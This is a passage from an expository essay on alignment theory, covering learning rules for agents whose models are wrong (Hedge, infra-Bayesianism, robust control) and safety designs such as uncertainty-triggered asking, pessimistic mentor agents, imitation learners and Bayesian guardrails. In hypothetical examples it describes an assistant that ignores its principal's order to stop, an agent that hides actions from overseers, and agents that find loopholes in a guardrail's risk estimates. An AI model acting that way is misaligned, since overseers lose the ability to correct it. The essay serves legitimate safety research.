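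Wyeth worries that computational superimitation seems to rest on completely different assumptions from assistance games, and that very few people understand its assumptions well enough to question them, though he doesn't claim to have found a flaw in the theory. He hopes that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have specified alignment correctly and then try to build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied for herself and her organisation, CORAL, but not for Appel. She welcomes criticism and wants to test the theory's assumptions extensively before anyone builds a superintelligence on it. CORAL would also support a global moratorium that applied to it, but without one she doesn't commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come. How reassuring this is depends on whether enough outsiders learn the theory to test its assumptions.

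### Whether a capable agent would simply learn what people are like

One objection is that a superintelligent agent would understand people well enough to correct a crude human model. This is partly right. Dragan recalls worrying, about ten years ago, that a cleaning robot might destroy a carefully built house of cards because it lacked the information that people value such things. In 2024 she could ask a language model and get the right answer. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests that with enough computing power, a human mind could become realizable for a learning algorithm even while the world as a whole remains far from realizable. An agent might then have an almost perfect model of its principal's behaviour.

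That model alone would not repair the assistance game. Observation can teach the agent $P(a\mid s)$, the probability that she takes each action in each situation. To infer her values, it needs $P(a\mid s,\theta)$, the probability that she would take the action if she had a given goal θ, but the data never include θ. If the designer has fixed this second probability, better prediction can make the error worse. Suppose the assistant with the wrong belief about bookings learns to predict her answers perfectly. It can then predict how she would judge 1,000 more bookings without asking her. If she would be wrong about 600 of them, these predicted answers alone would make it certain of the wrong goal, with odds of about 10^191 to 1.

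The objection is more convincing if the agent can also learn the link between goals and behaviour from what people write. People often comment on what others want and where they go wrong, and these comments contain many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say people share. A language model trained on such text may learn these assumptions, but a designer still has to make the agent act on that knowledge. Dragan says developers don't currently know how to extract this knowledge and make it the agent's target, so they train on human feedback, which can be wrong.

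She thinks asking the model directly is promising, but gives an example of why it wasn't yet reliable. When asked whether it would make people merely believe they were happy, a model said no if it had to explain its answer and yes if it didn't. One example from 2024 is weak evidence about today's models, and more consistent answers would strengthen the case for this approach.

Dragan also recommends that agents keep a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single estimate. This helps if the feedback never covered some feature of the world, because the agent can remain unsure whether people like it, but not if the feedback is systematically biased, because the agent will become confident in the wrong reward.

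An agent that understands people well isn't necessarily easier to correct, either. If it believes it is doing what people want, it has no reason to hide its actions, and Dragan expects overseers would have many chances to notice the error. If it knows people would disapprove but still pursues the mistaken goal from its training, hiding its actions helps it succeed. The assistant with the 20 answers is the first kind, so it would delete other people's reservations openly. Its principal could easily find out, but at odds of 729 to 1 the assistant might still ignore her order to stop.

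## Choosing a learning rule that does not need a correct model

The assistant with the 20 answers went wrong because it trusted the better of two bad explanations. A designer who expects every available model to be false can choose from three families of learning rules whose guarantees don't require a true one. Expert-advice rules do nearly as well as the best strategy in a fixed set. Infra-Bayesian rules secure the best result available to someone who knows a few facts about the world and assumes the worst about everything else. Robust rules from economics use an ordinary model but penalize plans that work only if the model is exactly right.

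All three rules assume that the agent can observe its reward or calculate it from what it observes. They protect an agent that is wrong about the world, but they don't correct mistakes about what its principal wants, so they wouldn't help that assistant. If its reward is a thumbs-up from its user, a rule that gets nearly as many thumbs-ups as the best strategy in its set will favour deleting other people's reservations.

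### Following the best of many experts

In this field, an expert is any rule that recommends an action in each round, such as a model together with the action that would be best if the model were true. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) traces the subject to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. The best-known algorithm is Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. Every action brings a loss between 0 and 1, and the agent proceeds as follows:

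1. Give each of the $N$ experts a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow its advice.
3. Find out what loss each expert's advice would have brought in that round, and multiply its weight by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate.

After $T$ rounds, an expert with total loss $L_i$ has a weight of $e^{-\eta L_i}$, so the sum of all the weights is at least $e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}}$. The sum also shrinks whenever the agent does badly. In a round where the agent's expected loss is $\ell$, the new sum is at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$ times the old one. Since the sum starts at $N$,

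$$e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}}\le N e^{-\eta L_{\text{agent}}+\eta^2T/8},$$

and taking logarithms gives

$$L_{\text{agent}}-L_{\text{best}}\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The left-hand side is the agent's regret, which is how much more it loses than the best expert. The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$. With a million experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 263, or about 0.026 a round. With 100 experts, it would be at most 0.015 a round, so the bound grows slowly with the number of experts.

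The proof resembles the one for the ln(1/w) bound because Hedge generalises Bayes' rule. Hedge is identical to Bayes' rule when the loss is log loss and $\eta$ is 1. With Hedge, the designer can instead use a loss that reflects the task, such as one that counts unforeseen accidents heavily.

The lower learning rate also makes the agent less dependent on luck. Suppose two experts bet on 10,000 flips of a fair coin, one always on heads and the other always on tails. Hedge, with $\eta$ at 0.024, typically ends up favouring the luckier expert by only 6.6 to one, whereas the Bayesian agent with two wrong models of a fair coin reached odds of about 10^24 to one.

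The bound holds for any sequence of losses, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm and its current weights. But it only limits how much more the agent loses than the best expert. If the environment always outputs the bit that the agent is less likely to guess, the agent's expected loss is at least 5,000 points over 10,000 rounds. The bound then implies that each of the million experts lost at least 4,737 points.

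Hedge needs a known limit on the size of the losses. If losses can occasionally be very large, the regret bounds for some algorithms contain an extra term. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* shows that this term can grow as $\sqrt{NT}$, which in the example would be 100,000, or ten times the number of rounds. The paper's own algorithms avoid this term, so their worst-case regret again grows as $\sqrt{T\ln N}$.

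The agent must also learn how the advice it ignored would have turned out. A trader can do this by looking up the prices of shares she didn't buy, but a doctor can't see how a patient would have responded to another drug. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) reports that if the agent sees only the loss from its own action, the best possible regret with $K$ actions grows as $\sqrt{KT}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With a million actions, this is smaller than $T$ only after more than a million rounds. With infinitely many actions, the agent has no useful guarantee unless the designer assumes something about how the losses of similar actions compare.

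In the mildest sense of "unpredictable", no theorem ties the agent's behaviour to its goal. Hedge rules this out when its conditions hold. An observer who knows the best expert's loss can bound the agent's expected loss without knowing anything about the true environment. She still can't tell which expert the agent will follow next, or whether it will ever stop switching.

### When actions change what comes next

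Hedge compares the agent with an expert who faces the same sequence of situations. That comparison is misleading if the agent's actions affect which situations arise. An example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, where each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. The agent uses Hedge with two experts, "always cooperate" and "always defect", and its opponent plays tit-for-tat.

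Whatever the opponent does in a given round, defecting earns 1/3 more than cooperating. After 1,000 rounds of a 10,000-round game, Hedge therefore favours defection at odds of about 2,600 to one. The opponent copies the agent, and both end up earning about 1/3 a round. By Hedge's own measure, the agent has done very well, because cooperating against an opponent who was defecting would have earned nothing. But if the agent had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have done so too, and the agent would have earned 2/3 a round.

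In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed a measure called policy regret that detects this failure. It compares the agent's reward with what the agent would have received by taking one fixed action from the beginning, including the effect this would have had on the opponent. In the example, policy regret is about 1/3 per round.

If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of past rounds, the agent can limit its policy regret by repeating the same action for a long block of rounds and comparing the average results of whole blocks. Against tit-for-tat, the agent averages nearly 2/3 a round in blocks of cooperation and little more than 1/3 in blocks of defection. But this method does not protect the agent against an opponent with unlimited memory. A grim-trigger player defects forever once the agent has defected, so trying defection even once lowers the agent's payoff by 1/3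 in every later round. Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every such opponent.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem whenever a reward depends on a long series of actions. Agnostic reinforcement learning asks the agent to do nearly as well as the best policy in a given set, without assuming that it has a correct model. In 2023, Zeyu Jia and colleagues studied when this is possible with a reasonable amount of experience. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) summarizes the literature as showing that the problem is usually statistically intractable, with good results only for very simple cases.

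Models make learning fast by ruling out possibilities, and a guarantee that rules nothing out loses this benefit. Suppose an agent must open a lock with 30 switches, and only one of about a billion settings works. If the agent could see after each attempt how every other setting would have done, Hedge would limit its regret to about 0.03 per attempt over 10,000 attempts. But it sees only the result of its own attempt, so it needs about 500 million attempts on average. Now suppose the agent tries the switches in order and the lock clicks after each correct one. An agent that knows what the clicks mean needs at most 31 attempts, but one that assumes nothing about them has no reason to use them.

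Comparing only with the best fixed choice in hindsight doesn't help either. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of environments in which regret measured this way grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

### Traps

Defecting against a grim-trigger player is a trap. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simpler example, in which an agent considers two worlds possible. In the first, choosing left on its first move leads to the best reward forever, and choosing right leads to the worst. In the second, the results are swapped. If the agent chooses left with probability $p$, its chance of permanent ruin is $1-p$ in the first world and $p$ in the second, so any learning rule has at least a one-half chance of ruin in one of them.

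The true world is in this agent's model class, so traps are a separate problem from unrealizability. If an agent ruins itself or its principal with a single irreversible action, that alone isn't evidence that its model class excludes the true world.

Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that the agent can reach any state from any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption and considers a weak standard of success. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected reward approaches the best still possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, because it could do no better there.

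Even this is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true environment doesn't offer near-perfect reward forever, then with probability one, any event the agent could cause either happens or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer do itself fatal harm.

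The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has opened a dangerous door three times and never opens it again, although it often has the chance. There is another computable environment that has behaved identically so far, but in which opening the door a fourth time leads to perfect reward forever. An agent that never opens the door again isn't optimal in that environment, so an agent that is optimal in every computable environment must keep opening it forever. If each opening has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 openings is about one in 22,000.

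Thompson sampling meets a weaker version of the standard, based on average performance over time, and a slightly weaker theorem applies to it. Thompson sampling also leads players to equilibrium in unknown games, so an agent that adopts it for that reason takes on this risk too.

The theorem does not apply to agents that aren't asymptotically optimal, such as AIXI. Cohen and colleagues give an example of how such a Bayesian agent stops exploring. The agent can always take a safe action with a reward of 1/2. A second action gives no reward until some unknown time and a reward of 1 after that, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, the chance that it ever will is below 1%, and another try would lower the expected value to less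 than 0.46. The agent therefore never tries it again, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable, although the agent may miss a better reward forever. Their remedy is an agent that lets a mentor explore for it.

The theorem lets an observer predict that the agent will eventually do whatever its designers most want it to avoid, unless it loses the ability to do so, but she can't use the theorem to predict when.

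### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism starts from irreflexivity, the argument that a learner needs too much computation to belong to its own model class. Its solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For each action $a$, a hypothesis $h$ gives a set $h(a)$ of probability distributions over what might happen, and makes no claim about which of them applies. An agent that knew $h$ to be true would choose

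$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \min_{P\in h(a)}\mathbb{E}_P[r],$$

which is the action with the best worst case.

Suppose lever L gives an average reward of 0.6, while an opponent the agent can't model sets the reward for lever M anywhere from 0 to 1. The worst case for M is 0, so the agent pulls L and averages 0.6 a round. If the opponent would have set M's reward to 1 every time, the agent misses out on an average of 0.4 a round.

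The agent can do better if its class also contains the hypothesis that M pays at least 0.9 on average. With a generous opponent, both hypotheses are true. Appel and Kosoy point out that a successful learner earns at least as much in the long run as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, so the agent would get at least 0.9. A hypothesis that rules nothing out is true in every world, but it guarantees only the worst possible payoff. The designer therefore still has to find a true hypothesis specific enough to be useful, but this is much easier than finding a complete and correct model.

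*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a bet in which this caution prevents a loss. A skilled predictor has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer, and asks whichever one it expects its opponent to get wrong. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answers have no influence on which question he gets, expects to win half the time and accepts. But he wins only if he would answer both questions correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses about 48 cents a round on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a hypothesis that allows for every way of choosing the question. She refuses the bet because she would lose money in the worst case.

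Hedge could also learn to refuse after enough rounds, if one of its experts always refuses. Kosoy and Pathak note that a problem with finitely many actions and nothing carried over between rounds reduces to one that existing algorithms can solve without models. This applies to the two levers as well. Infra-Bayesianism offers something new when there are too many actions to try one by one, or when the state of the world persists between actions.

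Kosoy gives an example with infinitely many actions, in which a city sets the length of every red and green light each day. The total number of leisure trips from one neighbourhood has a constant average, but how they divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A model with fixed probabilities for each setting is false, and methods for adversarial problems fail because a tiny change in the lights may cause a large change in traffic. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the average total and leave the division open.

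Her algorithm assumes that the most favourable hypothesis the data haven't ruled out is true, and assumes the worst about everything that hypothesis leaves open. It keeps choosing that hypothesis's best action until the results narrow the set of candidates enough. Compared with an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start and faced the worst case, its total loss grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss approaches zero. She acknowledges that this is a weaker standard than comparison with the best fixed action.

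The 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy extended this to a much wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning in which the state of the world persists within an episode but not between episodes. Their learner imitates a prediction market, much like the traders in logical induction. For problems with a finite table of states, the bound on its loss grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes $T$, whereas the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. If $T$ grows a thousandfold, the new bound grows about 32-fold and the old one 100-fold.

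These two papers don't show that an ordinary computer could run the algorithms in a reasonable time. This is a serious gap, because limited computation is one of the main reasons an agent lacks a correct model. Kosoy and Pathak partly filled this gap in October 2026 with an algorithm for problems in which the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball and the unknown hypothesis is a set of linear equations. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

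In the simpler of its two versions, the agent keeps a region of average results that its experience suggests are possible, and picks the action whose worst result in this region is best. It repeats that action for a block of rounds. If the block's average result falls outside the region, the agent expands the region to include that result. Each expansion increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of expansions grows only with the logarithm of the block's length. In every other block, the agent earns at least about as much as it expected. Over $T$ rounds, the loss grows as $T^{2/3}$. A second version, for which Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ends each block as soon as it has enough evidence, and its loss grows as $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss after a million rounds is 1,000 in the second version and 10,000 in the first.

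Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm for it. This happens if the actions form a shape with flat faces instead of a ball, or if the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by the probabilities of a finite list of events. In these cases, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which choosing the best action is easy but learning is still hard. The theory therefore has a practical algorithm for a narrow class of problems, but is still far from providing a learner for the open world.

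### What a worst-case guarantee permits

A guaranteed minimum reward doesn't prevent an agent from acting foolishly while its reward is above that minimum. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. With figures chosen for simplicity, a burn lowers the agent's reward by 1 and a rainy day lowers it by 3. None of the agent's hypotheses covers the weather. Its policy is to touch the stove every day as long as rain and sun strictly alternate, and never again once the pattern breaks.

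This policy meets the guarantee. In the worst case it rains every day, and the agent loses 3 a day. If the weather alternates and the agent burns its hand daily, it loses only 2.5 a day, so an imagined adversary gains nothing by keeping the pattern going. But if the real weather happens to alternate, the agent will burn its hand every day, even though it knows that the stove is hot.

Adding a hypothesis can correct this. Suppose the class includes the hypothesis that every second day is sunny. Under that hypothesis, the worst weather causes a loss of 1.5 a day, but the agent's policy lets the adversary raise the loss to 2.5. The policy then has a regret of 1 a day and no longer meets the guarantee. The hypothesis can be inexact as long as it accounts for enough of the good days. In the post's example of a far more complicated pattern, a simple hypothesis that describes most of the good events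 is sufficient.

The post concludes that current guarantees are "pretty weak", though better than those of classical learning theory. Its author also wrote a separate, mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism. The author doubts that anyone can specify a set of hypotheses broad enough to exclude such behaviour and still small enough for a realistic agent. One proposal is to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from unexplained events, but each of these hypotheses needs a defined averaging period. A limit on the average over every ten days fails in a world where good and bad spells keep getting longer, and an agent could test a limit on its lifetime average only by living through much of its life.

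In the comments on the post, Kosoy replied that an agent has to explore, and that chemists must once have looked foolish too. She expects natural algorithms to touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis makes that worthwhile. She proposed a stronger requirement to rule out the behaviour, but later withdrew it in its original form because two true hypotheses can call for incompatible policies. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit. The author accepts the need for exploration but still finds it odd that a guarantee about stoves can fail because the weather changes.

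An agent can also fall for false promises. Suppose its observations start to spell out a Morse code message promising a large reward if it keeps taking a low-reward action for a while. If nearly all the hypotheses in its class that predict such a message also predict that the promise is true, the agent complies. When the reward fails to arrive, a new message appears with an apology and another promise. With a suitably contrived prior, even the best possible policy for that prior can spend most of the agent's life obeying, whether the agent is Bayesian or infra-Bayesian.

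A more natural prior may prevent this without any change to the learning rule. In 2011, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane studied Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, on a sequence in which every second bit is 1 and the other bits may follow no computable pattern. The true source can then lie outside the model class, but they proved that the predictor still eventually assigns the regular bits a probability close to 1. It is unknown whether the same holds if the regular bits are slightly noisy, or if the agent has to act as well as predict. Their result weakens the case that a learner needs special hypotheses to learn a partial regularity, though Solomonoff induction is incomputable.

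So if there are no traps, an infra-Bayesian learner also avoids being unpredictable in the mildest sense, even in some problems where Hedge can't. An observer who knows a true hypothesis in the agent's class can calculate a minimum for its long-run average reward. But she can't rule out that the agent's behavior depends on small details of its prior, as the stove and Morse code examples show. This matters a lot to a principal who cares about how the agent behaves as well as how it scores.

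### Marking down a model that may be wrong

Economists arrived at worst-case rules partly by studying how people choose. In an experiment that Kosoy describes, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a $100 bet on red less if the ball comes from the unknown urn, and the same is true of a bet on black. No single probability of red can explain both judgements. Someone who thinks the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, and who values each bet by its lowest chance of winning, will pay up to $40 for either bet on that urn and up to $50 for either bet on the known one.

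This rule treats every probability inside the range as equally serious and ignores everything outside it. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a more gradual rule. The agent starts with one model $Q$ and imagines an adversary who can replace it with any other distribution $P$, but who pays a penalty in proportion to the KL divergence between them:

$$V(a)=\min_{P}\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[r(a)]+\lambda\,D(P\,\|\,Q)\big\}.$$

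A large $\lambda$ means that the agent trusts its model, and a small one means that it doesn't.

Suppose lever L always pays 0.6 and, according to the model, lever M pays 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing. An agent that trusts the model completely values M at 0.9. With $\lambda=1$, the adversary lowers the probability to 0.77 and the value falls to 0.84. With $\lambda=0.2$, the value is 0.45, so the agent prefers L. The agent switches from M to L when $\lambda$ falls below about 0.29.

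The formula includes a guarantee for a false model. Since $V(a)$ is a minimum over all distributions, it can't exceed the value of the bracket at the true distribution. The true expected reward of any action is therefore at least

$$V(a)-\lambda\,D(\text{truth}\,\|\,Q).$$

If M really pays with probability 0.8, its divergence from the model is 0.044 nats. With $\lambda=1$, the formula guarantees 0.797, close to 0.8. Unlike the bounds that depend on total variation distance, this bound remains useful when the model is slightly wrong.

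The guarantee is useless for events to which the model gives zero probability. Any distribution that allows such an event has infinite divergence from the model, so the adversary never proposes it and the bound on the reward is minus infinity. The rule protects an agent that has misjudged a probability, but not one that has never thought of a trap. Appel and Kosoy raise a related objection to bounds that grow with the distance between the environment and the model class. These bounds typically need a model that is good everywhere, whereas a realistic approximation often fails outside the region it was made for.

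Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci extended the rule to an agent with a set of models. The adversary's penalty then depends on the distance to the nearest model in the set. This separates uncertainty about which model is right from the concern that none of them is. As $\lambda$ grows, that concern disappears and the rule becomes a worst case over the listed models.

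None of these rules specifies how much the agent should distrust its models after they fail. Giacomo Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* proposes an agent whose distrust grows when even its best model explains the past poorly and fades when a model explains it well. The Bayesian agent whose favourite model predicted 800 successes in 1,000 tries got only 700, a record the model fits about 28 nats worse than the true rate does. That agent kept the model anyway, but Lanzani's would become more cautious. It would still miss errors that don't show up in the results, such as that of the manager who underrates her team.

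In the long run, an agent of this kind may behave like an ordinary maximiser of expected reward, like Hansen and Sargent's cautious agent, or like one that assumes the worst. Lanzani shows that the outcome depends on whether the agent's models are wrong and how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied with them.

He also finds that the changing level of distrust can make the agent cycle between bold and cautious actions. As a simplified example, suppose the agent's models misfit the results of a bold action by 0.028 nats a round and fit those of a cautious action perfectly, and the agent acts cautiously whenever the average misfit over its whole record exceeds 0.014. Bold actions raise the average until the agent becomes cautious, and cautious actions then lower it until the agent becomes bold again. In the long run it is bold half the time. An observer who knew the two misfits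 and the threshold could forecast that share, but she couldn't conclude from a long streak of cautious actions that the agent had given up the bold one.

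## Making the agent hold back when none of its models fits

All these learning rules leave the decision to the agent. A designer can instead build an agent that asks a person, or does nothing, when it is unsure. Researchers have proved guarantees for several such designs. In most of them, the agent judges how unsure it is by comparing the models it still finds plausible, so it can miss an error that all of those models share.

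### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells an old story about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then noticed that every Soviet tank in the pictures stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud. The network had learned to recognise brightness. A better classifier would have detected that its training pictures showed no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and prompted a person for help. Taylor and colleagues call the problem of building such a classifier inductive ambiguity identification.

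One approach is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and answers only if they all agree. Otherwise it says it doesn't know, and a person supplies the label. In the simplest case, there are $N$ hypotheses and each gives a definite answer to every question. Each label the learner asks for eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it asks at most $N-1$ times. If one hypothesis is true, no label can eliminate it, so a unanimous answer is always right.

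That last step of the proof assumes realizability. Suppose two hypotheses remain, that the user cares about the type of tank and that she cares about brightness, but she also wants the system to reject inflatable decoys. Both hypotheses classify a decoy of a Soviet tank in sunshine as a Soviet tank, so the learner gives the wrong answer without asking. It receives labels only where its hypotheses disagree, so it may never receive one that reveals the error.

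Taylor and colleagues report that a 2011 version by Szita and Szepesvári can handle some cases in which no hypothesis is true, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. Another method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, though the remaining 5% may include the one mistake that matters. The method doesn't need a true model, but it does need future examples to resemble past ones, and they won't if the Soviets start disguising their tanks.

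### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent that acts in the world can let a human mentor explore for it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that hands whole episodes to its mentor with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, it expects to gain only a finite amount of information in total, so it hands over episodes more and more rarely.

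This expectation is the agent's own, so it limits what happens in the real world only through the inequality behind the ln(1/w) bound, where $w$ is now the combined prior weight of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. If either is missing from the agent's classes, $w$ is zero and the proof no longer limits how often the agent asks.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) added a worst-case rule. The agent takes models in order of posterior weight until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the total, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models. It asks the mentor to act if that worst-case reward is zero, or if a rough estimate of what the mentor would earn exceeds it by a random margin.

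Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that the agent's models are able to detect. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice. Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. The designers don't have to know in advance which events are bad.

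The proof uses the same device as the dogmatic prior. Let $\mu_E$ be an environment that behaves like the true one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two, so $\mu_E$ has $c_E$ times the true environment's weight. The true environment's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior value. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps $\mu_E$ among the models it considers and expects no reward from any plan that starts with $E$.

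The required $\beta$ can be extremely close to 1. If $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-100}$ and $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$, a failure rate of 1% requires a $\beta$ within $10^{-38}$ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, because this can greatly raise the weight of the true model.

Both the theorem and the agent's performance guarantees assume that the true environment is in the agent's class of models. The performance guarantees are that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its requests die away. They also assume that the mentor's policy is in the class of policies the agent considers. The safety result can still partly hold without a true model, as our own short calculation for a toy case shows.

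Suppose the class has 1,000 models and includes, for each of them, a variant in which $E$ leads to zero reward forever. Suppose also that each variant has at least a tenth of the original's prior weight. Some model always has at least a thousandth of the total weight, so its variant has at least a ten-thousandth until $E$ happens. An agent with $\beta$ above 0.9999 will then never cause $E$ by its own choice, even if all 1,000 models are false. But it may keep asking its mentor forever, and the designer must still describe $E$ so that the class can include these variants.

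### Copying a person instead of earning a reward

The pessimistic agent still pursues reward, so it can come to act differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

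*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that only copies a human demonstrator. It needs models of her behaviour but not of the world. It uses a model only if that model's posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all others at least as probable. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks her to act with the remaining probability. If one model gives her a 60% chance of going left and a 40% chance of going right, and another gives 70% and 30%, the learner goes left 60% of the time, goes right 30% of the time and asks her to act the remaining 10%.

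If the demonstrator's true policy has prior weight $w$, the chance that it ever drops out of the set of policies the imitator takes seriously is at most $\alpha/w$. While it remains in the set, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action itself than the demonstrator would be to take it. The imitator also asks the demonstrator less often over time. If people and surroundings react the same way regardless of who chose the action, events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator.

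In a toy test, the imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models and an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$. No client left in any of the 20 runs, which lasted 32,768 steps each. The imitator asked an average of 487 questions per run, or about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps that called for a recommendation.

The proven bounds guarantee far less than this performance. For the toy test, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about $2\times10^{50}$, but that sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway. With two actions, 100 steps, a $w$ of 0.1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the bound on unlikely events is also uninformative unless the event has a probability below about $10^{-7400}$ under the demonstrator.

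All these results assume that the demonstrator's exact policy is in the model class. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often infeasible, because no computational model will match a person perfectly. They think it's plausible that if the closest model makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator will too, but they don't prove this.

### Checking each action before it happens

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that can reject another system's actions. The guardrail keeps a posterior over theories, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. It relies on whichever still-plausible theory gives the highest probability.

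Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and give probabilities of harm of 0.1%, 2% and 60%. The weighted average is 0.87%, so a guardrail that rejected actions with an average risk above 1% would allow this one. Bengio and colleagues' main rule selects plausible theories in the same way as the imitator. It rejects the action whether $\alpha$ is 0.05, which excludes the third theory and gives a risk of 2%, or 0.005, which includes the third theory and gives a risk of 60%.

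If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the reported risk is never below the true risk for any action. When observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule multiplies each theory's weight by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the largest product. After enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

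Both proofs require the true theory to have positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues remark that when the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it. The result about beliefs then still holds for those theories, but the bound on harm does not, because the closest theory may understate the danger, like the model that was right about a coin but not about accidents.

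A test of the guardrails used a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a reward is too high. The true reward rule was among the 1,024 the agent considered, so the test didn't cover the case where all of the agent's models are wrong. A low $\alpha$ prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, while an $\alpha$ near 1 allowed frequent explosions. A 95% guarantee would need an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrails are overcautious.

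Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to work with partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly. They also ask how to stop the acting agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and a larger group proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. One intended use is as a guardrail of this kind.

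### When the plausible models agree and are all wrong

The agent that watched 10,000 flips of a fair coin and became almost certain of 2/3 would pass any test based on disagreement between its models. The odds against its other model were about $10^{24}$ to one, so an agent with an $\alpha$ of $10^{-14}$ would ignore that model and see no disagreement to ask about.

The imitator can do worse, because it learns about the demonstrator only by asking her. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, and the imitator has two models, which give heads probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. At first it picks heads a third of the time, tails a third of the time, and asks the rest of the time. After about 2,200 answers on average, the posterior probability of one model falls below the threshold of $10^{-14}$, and the imitator never asks again.

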